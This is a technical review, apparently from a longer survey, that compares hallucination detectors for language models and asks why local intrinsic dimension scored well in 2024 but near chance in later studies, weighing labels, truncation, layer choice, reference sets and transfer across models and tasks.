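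| Detector | What it needs besides the answer | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.712 | 0.760 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| P(True) | One more prompt | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Five samples with probabilities | 0.697 | 0.661 | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | Five samples with probabilities | 0.660 | 0.625 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
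| EigenScore | Activations of five samples | 0.645 | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.598 |
| SAPLMA | Activations and labels | 0.760 | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| MIND | Activations and training without labels | 0.784 | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.783 |

SAPLMA scored between 0.74 and 0.81 here, whereas Yin and colleagues' version averaged about 0.62 across their zero-shot tests. The models, labels and activations differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But Wang and colleagues' probes also did well, which suggests that the probe that LID beat in 2024 was unusually weak.

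Perplexity, the simplest method in the table, measures how improbable the answer's tokens were under the model that generated them. The main argument for LID is that it needs neither extra samples nor a trained classifier, but the same is true of perplexity and P(True). They also don't need a reference set or access to activations, and in this benchmark they had a higher average than semantic entropy on all four models. P(True) did badly on Llama-2 in Yin and colleagues' tests, but it seems much more useful with newer models trained to follow instructions.

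Access to activations wasn't enough to make a detector good. CCS and HaloScope, two other methods that read activations without correctness labels, scored no higher than 0.62 on question answering with any of the four models. CCS looks for a direction that gives consistent results for a statement and its negation, and HaloScope estimates which unlabelled answers are probably wrong. The exception was MIND, which Li and colleagues classify as unsupervised and which was close to SAPLMA or better on every model. A low score for LID would therefore be normal for a label-free method that uses activations, though not inevitable.

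The ranking of detectors changes with the task. On calling software tools correctly with Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.93. On mathematics with Qwen3-14B, length-normalised entropy (0.825) and EigenScore (0.820) both beat SAPLMA (0.772). On code with Llama-3.2-3B, P(True) and EigenScore (both 0.774) also beat SAPLMA (0.732). On summaries, no detector got above 0.70 with any of the four models.

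Some of these differences are probably noise. The benchmark uses one random seed and tests trained detectors on a fifth of each dataset. HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, has 164 problems, so its test set has at most 33 answers. Of the hundreds of values in the main table, dozens are only just above 0.5 and none is below it. Some should have fallen below by chance, so Li and colleagues may have chosen the direction of each score that favoured the detector, as Cho and colleagues did for LID. This would make the weakest detectors look slightly better than they are and hardly affect the strongest.

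### Other scores based on the spread of activations

EigenScore, which Chao Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses the idea that activations spread out more when a model is likely to be wrong. The method samples several answers to one question, takes a middle-layer activation for each, and computes the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which measure how far the activations spread in each direction. If the answers all have the same meaning, the activations lie close together and the score is low.

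This makes EigenScore closer to semantic entropy than to LID. Both measure disagreement between sampled answers, EigenScore in their activations and semantic entropy in their meaning, so both miss a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. LID compares one answer with answers to other questions, so it could in principle catch such an error. EigenScore's eigenvalues also grow when the activations move further apart, even if they still vary in the same directions, whereas LID doesn't depend on scale.

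EigenScore did better than LID in Wang and colleagues' tests, slightly on Llama (0.550 against 0.530) and clearly on Mistral (0.714 against 0.558), where it had the highest average of the label-free methods in the table. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, EigenScore was no better than semantic entropy on question answering and much worse than perplexity. Perplexity needs only the token probabilities of a single answer, so even a user who could draw five samples and access activations would have done better on those questions with perplexity than with EigenScore.

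D-Score applies the idea to one text. It collects the activations of all $N$ tokens at one layer into a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the activations extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The score is the number of directions that are not much weaker than the strongest:

$$D_\tau = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \sigma_i \ge \frac{\sigma_1}{\tau}.$$

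If the singular values are 100, 40, 15, 8 and 3 and $\tau$ is 10, the threshold is 10 and the D-Score is 3. *D-Score* proves that the score rises by at least $q$ if an unsupported claim adds $q$ new directions that are perpendicular to the existing ones and strong enough to pass the threshold. The proof doesn't show that unsupported claims do this, which has to be tested with experiments.

D-Score needs no samples or reference set, and only a few labelled examples to set its layer and thresholds. It counts linear directions, so a text whose activations follow a curve can have a high D-Score and a low intrinsic dimension. It also can't exceed the number of tokens, and long or varied texts may score higher whether or not they are true. For a two-word trivia answer, most of the activation matrix would come from the question, so D-Score suits longer texts, where LID has had little testing.

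The experiments in *D-Score* used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B. The AUROC was between 0.629 and 0.670 on FAVA-Annotation, a set of model responses in which people marked factual errors, and between 0.573 and 0.615 on summaries from the RAGTruth dataset. These values are for the best layer of each model, which a user wouldn't know in advance. The comparison with simpler methods is also questionable because three uncertainty baselines have the same AUROC for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to two decimal places in percentage form, which looks like a copying error. The baselines did not include LID.

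D-Score consistently outperformed the most similar method, the Hidden Score from the 2024 detector LLM-Check, which averages the logarithms of the singular values instead of counting them. However, the Hidden Score is a weak baseline. When Cho and colleagues ran it on TruthfulQA with GPT-2-Large, its AUROC was between 0.513 and 0.528 at all eight layers they tried, which is close to chance. LID was also close to chance there, while the class averages reached 0.79 with the same model.

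D-Score assumes that the model has some internal sign that a claim is unsupported. To check this, its developers asked each model whether a text contained a hallucination, then dropped the hallucinated texts that the model failed to flag. The AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 for Llama-3-8B, by less than 0.02 for Vicuna, and not at all for Llama-2-7B. The Llama-3 subset had only 118 texts, so the sampling error is about 0.05 and the Llama-3 increase could be due to chance.

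### Whether LID adds information to other detectors

A detector that is weak by itself can still improve a stronger one. Suppose entropy averages one unit higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, but also varies randomly with a standard deviation of one unit, and varies by the same amount between subjects because some have more possible answers than others. Its AUROC would be 0.69. If local dimension reflected only the subject, its AUROC would be 0.5, but subtracting it from entropy would remove the variation between subjects and raise the AUROC to 0.76.

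Yin et al., Wang et al. and Cho et al. all compare LID with other detectors one at a time, so their AUROC values can't show whether adding LID to another detector improves it. The direct test would be to train one small classifier on entropy and LID together and another on entropy alone, then compare them on new answers. This takes only a few hundred labels because there are only two inputs. A researcher could do the same with a probe's output in place of entropy.

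LID seems less likely to improve on a probe than on entropy, because the probe already uses the activation from which LID is computed. Cho and colleagues averaged the predictions of several classifiers that used the same activations in different ways, including nearest neighbours and local density, and got an AUROC of 0.764, while the best single classifier had 0.773. They concluded that the classifiers made largely the same mistakes. LID wasn't among those classifiers, and it might make different mistakes because, unlike them, it uses no labels and depends on the whole reference set. But its AUROC in the same study was so close to 0.5 that it could contribute only through a correction like the one for subjects.

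## Why the original and later results differ

On the three datasets that both studies used, Yin and colleagues' detector had an average AUROC of 0.749 with Llama-2-7B. Wang and colleagues' LID baseline averaged 0.507 with Llama-3.1 and 0.525 with Mistral. The studies differed in the models they used, how they graded answers, where an answer ended, and possibly the estimator's settings. Neither study changed these one at a time, so the evidence about each of them is indirect.

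### ROUGE labels and judge labels

Yin and colleagues labelled answers with ROUGE-L, whereas Wang and colleagues used a language-model judge for answers that didn't exactly match the reference. Labelling errors can inflate a detector's AUROC if they correlate with its scores.

*The Illusion of Progress* measures this effect by scoring the same detectors against both kinds of label. It tests the two models that Wang and colleagues later used, on questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD (without the passages) and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. It does not test LID.

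Three annotators first marked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers by hand. Precision in the table is the share of answers the method flagged as wrong that the annotators also called wrong, and recall is the share of answers the annotators called wrong that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| Language-model judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

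One passage in the paper describes ROUGE-L as having high precision, which contradicts these figures. If the last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the figures fit a sample of 70 wrong answers and 130 correct ones. ROUGE-L would then have flagged 67 of the wrong answers and 100 of the correct ones. The judge would also have flagged 67 wrong answers, but only 24 correct ones.

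According to the appendix, the researchers picked answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, which would exaggerate ROUGE-L's errors. They can't have picked the whole sample this way, because exactly one of the two methods would then have flagged each wrong answer and their recalls would add up to 1, which they don't. ROUGE-L also looks just as bad on the full NQ-Open results for Mistral, where it accepted 7.8% of the answers and the judge accepted 39.0%. It therefore rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted.

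ROUGE-L's most frequent error is rejecting long correct answers. A model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is just "1813", so only one of the answer's twelve words matches, and the balanced score is 0.15. A short wrong answer can score higher. "23 episodes" gets 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", which is enough to pass.

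The length of an answer therefore predicts its ROUGE-L label, whether or not the answer is correct. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three datasets, with no examples in the prompt.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
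| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

With ROUGE-L labels, counting the tokens in the answer beat every published detector in the comparison. With judge labels, length still had an AUROC of 0.64, because wrong answers tend to be longer. Putting five examples in the prompt and averaging length over ten sampled answers gave a higher AUROC of 0.721 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral. Semantic entropy, which needs the same ten samples, scored 0.773 and 0.732.

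Among the published detectors, perplexity's score fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 on NQ-Open with Mistral. The abstract reports this as a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is 31%.

Effective rank is the closest relative of LID in the table. It is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th eigenvalue in the total for the covariance matrix of the final layer's activations. Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4, and eigenvalues with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 2.2. Its AUROC fell by 0.13 on Llama and 0.15 on Mistral when the labels changed. If LID lost as much, its average of 0.749 would fall to about 0.61, which is more than half of the way down to Wang and colleagues' values.

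That is probably an overestimate. The covariance matrix appears to have one row per token, so a longer answer can have a higher effective rank just because it has more tokens. Effective rank's correlation with length was 0.76 on Llama and 0.80 on Mistral. LID uses the activation of a single token, so length can only affect it indirectly.

Yin and colleagues also tested other labels for Llama-2-7B's answers, one set from a lower ROUGE-L cut-off and one from an entailment model. They added SAR, an uncertainty measure that weights tokens by their relevance.

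| Labels | Detector | CoQA | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, 0.5 | Semantic entropy | 0.690 | 0.718 | 0.781 |
| ROUGE-L, 0.5 | LID-GeoMLE | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.791 |
| ROUGE-L, 0.3 | Semantic entropy | 0.683 | 0.726 | 0.791 |
| ROUGE-L, 0.3 | SAR | 0.694 | 0.731 | 0.795 |
| ROUGE-L, 0.3 | LID-GeoMLE | 0.756 | 0.784 | 0.801 |
| Entailment | Semantic entropy | 0.666 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
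| Entailment | SAR | 0.671 | 0.758 | 0.783 |
| Entailment | LID-GeoMLE | 0.735 | 0.781 | 0.790 |

With entailment labels, LID's score fell by 0.03 on CoQA and rose by 0.01 on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA it still scored higher than the next-best method, 0.781 against 0.758.

The entailment check that Yin and colleagues used could reject long correct answers, as ROUGE-L could. They took the reference answer as the premise and asked whether the model's answer followed from it. The reference "1813" doesn't imply that Jane Austen wrote the book, so an answer that gave the right year and also named her as the author could fail.

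On TriviaQA, though, ROUGE-L can't have marked many correct answers wrong. Llama-2-7B was right on 66% of the questions by the stricter ROUGE-L cut-off, which Yin and colleagues say roughly matches its published accuracy. Mistral, by comparison, was right on 29% by ROUGE-L and 65% by the judge in *The Illusion of Progress*. The labels therefore explain almost none of LID's fall on TriviaQA and probably only a little on CoQA. They could explain much more on HotpotQA, where Llama-2-7B's accuracy by ROUGE-L was only 26% and Yin and colleagues didn't try other labels.

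### Where the answer ends

Unlike Mistral, Llama often kept writing until it reached Wang and colleagues' limit of 30 tokens. Asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", then wrote that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes. In another case it wrote that a radio station was in the Ozark Mountains and repeated this until it ran out of tokens. The wrong answers that Yin and colleagues print, such as "John Cusack", stop after the answer.

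First-sentence truncation removes the extra text. A simple program reads the answer from the left and cuts it at the first full stop that isn't part of an ellipsis, a decimal number, an abbreviation or someone's initials. LID and the probe then use the activation at the cut, and the entropies use sampled answers cut in the same way. These are the average AUROC values over Wang and colleagues' five question-answering datasets:

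| Detector | Llama, last token | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, last token | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| EigenScore | 0.550 | 0.776 | 0.714 | 0.740 |
| Probe at the FEPoID layer | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

The truncated results better reflect how these detectors perform on Llama. On TriviaQA, truncation raised semantic entropy's score from 0.551 to 0.815. *The Illusion of Progress* reports 0.832 for semantic entropy with the same model, dataset and kind of label, which is much closer to the truncated score.

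Truncating run-on answers raised LID's AUROC on TriviaQA by only 0.054 with Llama, to 0.555, while the other detectors in the table gained between 0.15 and 0.23. With Mistral, LID gained 0.005, to 0.490. Its AUROC in 2024 was 0.771, so run-on answers can explain about a fifth of the fall on Llama and hardly any of it on Mistral.

Wang and colleagues investigated why truncation helps probes using the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to the other group. Truncation moved Llama's correct and wrong answers further apart, which a probe can use, and raised the score from 0.006 to 0.101 on TriviaQA and from 0.012 to 0.261 on PsiLoQA. On HotpotQA the score stayed at about zero, although the probe improved there too. The intrinsic dimension at the chosen layer barely changed, meaning that the answers as a whole still varied in about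 as many directions as before. This fits the small gain for LID, although a dimension for the whole dataset can't show what happened around individual answers.

### The choice of layer

The 2024 rule picks the layer just above the one with the highest summed dimension. It can pick a poor layer in newer models because their dimension often peaks a second time near the output, and this later peak is usually higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the middle peak comes from the abstract meaning of the text, and that the later one appears because the model brings back information about particular words as it prepares to choose the next token. On HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA, the highest dimension was often in a very late layer, where probes did worse.

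Their alternative, the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), works as follows:

1. Compute the TwoNN dimension of all the training and validation answers at every layer.
2. List the layers where the dimension is higher than at both neighbouring layers.
3. Starting from the bottom, check each of these peaks against the next $w$ layers. Discard the peak if the dimension climbs at every step from the first of those layers to the last and ends higher than the peak.
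4. Take the lowest peak that survives, or the lowest peak of all if none does.

For example, suppose $w$ is 3 and the dimension from layer 8 to layer 16 is 12, 14, 13, 15, 17, 18, 16, 14 and 13, then later rises to a maximum of 20 at layer 30. Layer 9 is a peak, but the dimension climbs from 13 to 17 over the next three layers, so the rule discards it. Layer 13 is also a peak, and the dimension falls after it, so the rule selects layer 13. The 2024 rule would select layer 31.

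Wang and colleagues used $w = 7$ for most models. Six increases in a row after a peak are rare, so at this setting the rule will usually take the first peak. They report that the results change little with $w$, although a larger value visibly helped on TriviaQA after truncation.

FEPoID uses dimension only to choose a layer. A trained probe detects the hallucinations, so the high AUROC doesn't show whether wrong answers have a higher local dimension.

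In an extra test on Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues trained linear probes at the layer selected by FEPoID and at the three layers on either side. The FEPoID layer was the best of the seven on three datasets and within 0.003 of the best on CoQA and TriviaQA. However, a researcher with labels for a probe could instead train one at every layer and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. On the question-answering datasets, this gave an average AUROC within 0.01 of FEPoID's on both main models and took about 30 seconds per dataset instead of 10.

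A poor choice of layer might explain LID's low scores. Wang and colleagues also trained probes at the layer with the highest dimension, which is just below the layer that LID should use. The table compares these probes with LID and with probes at the FEPoID layer, for Llama after truncation.

| Questions | Probe, highest dimension | Probe, FEPoID | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.858 | 0.858 | 0.554 |
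| SQuAD | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.573 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.665 |
| HotpotQA | 0.772 | 0.829 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA | 0.807 | 0.878 | 0.555 |

On CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA, the probe's AUROC is the same to four decimal places under both rules, so they must have selected the same layer. The late peak in dimension led to a poor layer only on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Yet LID's AUROC averaged 0.563 on those two datasets and also 0.563 on CoQA and SQuAD, where the layer with the highest dimension was a good one.

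This isn't conclusive, because the best layer for a probe may not be the best for LID. Wang and colleagues also report a relatively large gap between LID's AUROC at its selected layer and at its best layer. But finding the best layer requires labels, and picking the highest of 32 AUROC values slightly overstates any detector's performance.

### How benchmarks produce wrong answers

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how researchers build benchmarks. They tested 22 detectors on six benchmarks, using Llama-3.3-70B for the full comparison. In four of the benchmarks, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the model reads text that already contains a correct and a hallucinated answer. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the model writes its own answer, which human experts or an automated judge then label.

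As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored answers by how closely their wording matched the reference answer, without using the model. This control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical benchmark MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They conclude that a detector with a similar score may have picked up only differences in wording.

The control is less convincing than it looks because it uses the reference answer, which a real detector never has. It shows that wrong answers are worded differently from the reference, but a detector that can't see the reference might not be able to use that difference. DRIFT, the paper's own probe, provides stronger evidence. It uses changes in activations between four upper layers, and its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the ready-made answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

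Some of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's figures are also inconsistent. They write that the control scored near 0.5 on the two benchmarks with freely written answers, but their main table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. They also write that every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

Ready-made answers can't explain the fall in LID's AUROC. Yin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested LID on answers that the models wrote themselves, so this artefact can't have raised either set of scores. Cho and colleagues used ready-made answers, but LID still scored close to chance. The artefact may have widened the gap between LID and probes in their tests, since a trained classifier can learn differences in wording.

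LID isn't among the 22 detectors tested on HaluBench, but similar methods are. SAPLMA and DRIFT both had an AUROC of 0.91, while most detectors that need no correctness labels scored between 0.50 and 0.68. LID's later AUROC of 0.55 is therefore unremarkable for a label-free detector, and its 0.75 from 2024 is unusually high.

### Settings of the estimator

The three studies that tested LID report different amounts of detail about how they ran it.

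| Setting | Yin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Plain and GeoMLE | Not stated | Plain |
| Neighbours ($T$) | 500 | Not stated | 20 |
| Reference set | Answers to the same dataset, 2,000 generated; unclear whether wrong ones are included | Not stated | Correct and wrong answers mixed |
| Suspect direction | High dimension | Not stated | Whichever gave the higher AUROC |

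A reversed sign does not explain the difference. If Wang and colleagues had mistakenly treated low dimension as suspect instead of high dimension, an AUROC of 0.75 would have become 0.25, but their values for LID are between 0.49 and 0.67.

The estimator also matters little, since the plain version did almost as well as GeoMLE in 2024.

The number of neighbours could account for somewhat more. If Wang and colleagues kept $T = 500$ but used their 10,000 training and validation answers as the reference set, each neighbourhood would have contained 5% of the set instead of 25%. Yin and colleagues' detector improved as $T$ approached $n$, where the estimate is hardly local, so a smaller share probably hurts performance. But in their tests, about 200 neighbours matched the best entropy method, which had an AUROC of about 0.7 without examples in the prompt. A poor choice of $T$ might therefore lower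 the AUROC by around 0.05.

The remaining possible explanation is the choice of reference set. Wrong answers look like outliers against a set of only correct answers, but a set that mixes correct and wrong answers can hide the shift between them. If Yin and colleagues used only correct answers and Wang and colleagues used a mixed set, LID's AUROC would have fallen even on identical activations.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the correct and wrong answers form two spherical Gaussian clusters in ten dimensions, with centres 1.6 standard deviations apart. A linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.87, about the same as Wang and colleagues' probes after truncation, while a detector that scored each answer by its distance from the centre of the correct ones would have an AUROC of about 0.64. Local dimension is only an indirect measure of that distance, so it would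 probably do no better.

For distance alone to give LID an AUROC of 0.77, the centres of the correct and wrong answers would have to be 2.4 standard deviations apart, and a probe would then have an AUROC of 0.96. Yin and colleagues' own probe reached only 0.62 on TriviaQA, although it seems to have been unusually weak. A reference set of correct answers could raise LID's AUROC from chance to perhaps 0.6, but it is unlikely to explain all of the 2024 result unless wrong answers also vary in more directions than correct ones.

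### The unexplained part

After truncation, LID's AUROC on TriviaQA was still 0.22 lower with Llama than in 2024, and 0.28 lower with Mistral. The change to entailment labels can't explain this, because LID did slightly better with them than with ROUGE-L. The choice of layer might explain some of the gap, because the late peak made the 2024 rule select a poor layer. On CoQA, AUROC was 0.21 lower with Llama and 0.24 lower with Mistral. The label change accounts for about 0.03 of that, and the layer was apparently a good one for Llama. The gap is smallest on HotpotQA, at 0.14 with Llama and 0.15 with Mistral, and faulty labels could have raised the 2024 figure most there.

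Most of the fall on TriviaQA and CoQA therefore has no established cause. Under the assumptions above, the makeup of the reference set could explain up to about half of it. The difference in models may explain the rest. Yin and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and found that the wrong answers as a group had a higher dimension than the correct ones. Wang and colleagues report the dimension of all answers together, so it isn't clear whether the two groups still differ in Llama-3.1 or Mistral. A mistake in one of the programs could also have contributed to the fall.

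One experiment could separate these explanations. It would run the same LID code on answers from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with each answer cut to its first sentence and the same judge marking all of them. Running it once with a mixed reference set and once with a reference set of only correct answers would show how much the reference set matters. If LID scored about 0.75 on Llama-2 and 0.55 on Llama-3.1 with the same kind of reference set, the difference would have to come from the models. If it scored about 0.55 on both, the 2024 result would have depended on something in the original set-up.

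## Transfer across models, tasks and question domains

In their main experiments, Yin and colleagues gave each dataset its own reference set, so the detector compared trivia answers with other trivia answers. A general-purpose assistant gets questions on any subject, so its operator would have to store one reference set in advance and use it for questions on other subjects, and perhaps for later versions of the model.

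### Neighbours from another dataset

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatched reference set by taking the neighbours from a different dataset. The table's rows are the datasets whose answers they scored, and its columns are the datasets that supplied the neighbours.

| Answers scored | TriviaQA neighbours | HotpotQA neighbours | TydiQA neighbours | CoQA neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
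| TriviaQA | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.747 |
| HotpotQA | 0.729 | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.753 |
| TydiQA | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.745 | 0.751 |
| CoQA | 0.745 | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.763 |

Neighbours from the same dataset as the answers gave an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.740 for neighbours from a different dataset. The largest loss was 0.039, for CoQA answers with HotpotQA neighbours. The model and estimator are not named, but the same-dataset values are identical to those for LID-MLE on Llama-2-13B in the paper's main results.

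These losses are small, but the detector's lead was also small. LID-MLE beat semantic entropy on all four datasets for this model with matched neighbours, but in only six of the twelve combinations with mismatched neighbours, and in none of the three CoQA combinations.

Yin and colleagues also write that detection improves when the reference answers come from a dataset on which the model is more accurate. Their example is using TydiQA neighbours for HotpotQA, but in their table this slightly lowers AUROC, from 0.747 to 0.744. TydiQA neighbours did raise AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.748 to 0.765, the largest gain in the table, but this contradicts the claim because the 13B model was right on only 50% of TydiQA, compared with 72% of TriviaQA. CoQA neighbours raised AUROC on HotpotQA and TydiQA, as the claim would imply, but only by 0.006 each, which could easily be noise. TriviaQA, the dataset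 with the highest accuracy, was a worse reference set than the matched one for all three of the others. The best evidence for the claim is that HotpotQA, where accuracy was only 33%, supplied the worst neighbours for every other dataset.

AUROC on CoQA fell by only 0.018 when the neighbours came from TriviaQA instead of CoQA, which is surprising for a local measure. CoQA prompts contain a passage and TriviaQA prompts don't, so their activations probably form separate clouds, which would leave a CoQA answer with no close neighbours among TriviaQA answers. The estimate for such an isolated point depends mostly on the distance and spread of the TriviaQA cloud, which have little to do with the number of directions in which CoQA activations vary.

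Like the improvement with very large neighbourhoods, this suggests that the useful information isn't very local. But Yin and colleagues don't report the distances between datasets, so the clouds may overlap. The test also changed only the subject and the prompt format. All four datasets contain English questions with short answers, and the same model wrote every answer.

### One threshold for several datasets

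The GeoMLE averages given earlier suggest that one threshold wouldn't work for several datasets. They were 8.68 for correct answers and 11.97 for wrong ones on TriviaQA, but 13.98 and 16.10 on CoQA. The AUROC values in the table don't measure whether a threshold transfers between datasets.

If scores within each group are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for both groups in a dataset, then Llama-2-7B's AUROC values of 0.771 on TriviaQA and 0.767 on CoQA imply standard deviations of about 3.1 and 2.1, respectively. The table shows the share of answers that three possible thresholds would flag.

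| Threshold | TriviaQA, wrong | TriviaQA, correct | CoQA, wrong | CoQA, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 | 70% | 30% | over 99% | 96% |
| 12.5 | 43% | 11% | 96% | 76% |
| 15.0 | 17% | 2% | 70% | 31% |

The threshold of 10.3 is about halfway between the two TriviaQA averages and works reasonably there, but on CoQA it flags nearly every answer. The threshold of 15.0 suits CoQA but misses five out of six wrong TriviaQA answers. The threshold between them does badly on both datasets. These percentages depend on how well the bell curves fit the data, but the gap between the two datasets' averages does not.

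Even an AUROC computed on the mixed answers can hide this. If 1,000 answers from each dataset were pooled, at Llama-2-7B's accuracy on each, the same bell curves would give an AUROC of about 0.73. CoQA answers would fill the top of the ranking, and because the model makes more errors on CoQA (43% against 34%), part of that AUROC would come from recognising the dataset.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, measured a similar effect for a trained probe. The probe is for retrieval-augmented generation, where a model receives passages to use in its response, and it checks whether those passages support the response. The responses came from six models with hallucination rates from 9.3% to 55.8%. The probe's AUROC was 0.894 on all responses together and averaged 0.857 when calculated separately for each model.

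The probe also performed worse on some models at a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, was 0.763 overall but about 0.40 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the two models with hallucination rates near 10%. Part of that drop comes from the low rates themselves, because at the same false-alarm rate, a larger share of flags are wrong when real errors are rarer.

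An operator who knew each question's domain could set a separate threshold for each domain, for example by flagging the 30% of answers with the highest dimension. This needs no labels, but it needs a batch of answers from every domain, and it flags 30% of them whether the model gets a tenth or half of them wrong. Using one reference set for all domains might make the dimension scales more similar, but Yin and colleagues report only AUROC for mismatched neighbours, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

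### Other models and later versions of the same model

A reference set built from one model's activations can't be used for another model. The two models' activation vectors may differ in length, and even if they don't, the same position means different things in each, so distances between them are meaningless. The method can be repeated on another model with a new reference set, but it gave results close to chance on Llama-3.1, Mistral and most of the models in the TruthfulQA test.

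Updating a model may also make its stored activations obsolete. In the experiment described earlier, the summed dimension of Llama-2-7B's answers rose along with accuracy over 3,000 steps of instruction tuning. Yin and colleagues suggest using this sum to choose between saved versions of a model.

Because of this rise, a detector's threshold chosen before the tuning would flag more answers afterwards, although the model had become more accurate. If the operator also kept the old reference set, any shift in activations between the old and tuned networks would make each new answer look isolated and raise its estimate further. Yin and colleagues didn't test an old reference set on a tuned model. The safe course is to regenerate the reference answers, 2,000 of them in their set-up, and choose the layer again. This requires no labelling if a mixed reference set is good enough, whereas retraining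 a probe after every update would require fresh labels.

They also don't report how well the detector worked at any point during the tuning. Those results would help explain the later ones, because Wang and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 and Mistral, while the 2024 experiments used base models. If the AUROC on Llama-2-7B had fallen from 0.77 towards 0.55 over those 3,000 steps, instruction tuning would be the obvious explanation. It probably isn't the only cause, since LID also scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on the three GPT-2 models, which are base models too, though their small size and the use of ready-made answers could also explain those scores.

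The three studies that tested LID on text used models ranging from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Llama-2-13B. None reports a test on a larger model, a model released in 2026, or a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning models would raise a new difficulty because the last token's vector depends on all the text before it. The same short answer could have quite different activations after two different chains of reasoning, so much of the variation between neighbours might come from the reasoning.

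Probes don't transfer between models either. Cho and colleagues trained a probe on GPT-2 and applied it to GPT-2-Medium, where it had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium itself. In the other direction, AUROC was 0.50. Between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, whose activations they reduced to a common length, AUROC was 0.44 to 0.48.

Rathmayr and colleagues get around the problem by probing the activations of a second model, the observer, as it reads the passages, the question and the finished response. The probe is a logistic regression on the average activation of the response's tokens at a middle layer, reduced to 512 dimensions. They trained it on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, in which people had marked unsupported text. With the largest of four observers, Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.811 on GPT-4's responses to 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's. Since all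 six generating models had also supplied training data, they retrained the probe with one of them left out, and estimate that this lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so the test gives little evidence of how the probe would do on responses from a much stronger model.

An observer model, which reads text that another model generated, would also suit LID. All the activations would come from the observer, so the same reference set would still work if the generating model changed, even to one whose internals are inaccessible. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't try this. Cho and colleagues ran a similar test on TruthfulQA, in which the models only read the answers, and LID performed near chance.

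### Tasks beyond short answers

Yin and colleagues tested only question answering and encouraged others to try different tasks and languages. Wang and colleagues added more question-answering datasets, and Cho and colleagues added confident misconceptions. None of the three groups reported LID results for summaries, long free-form answers or tool calls.

Long responses would probably need a change to the method, because LID uses only a single token at the end and a summary can mix correct and false sentences. Rathmayr and colleagues compared ways of reading a long response with probes trained on 5,000 examples. Averaging the activations of all the response's tokens gave an AUROC between 0.733 and 0.803 for the four observers, while using only the second-to-last token gave 0.632 to 0.703, even at its best layer. LID could use averaged activations too, but the reference set's activations would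 have to be averaged the same way, and there is no evidence on whether wrong responses would still have the higher dimension.

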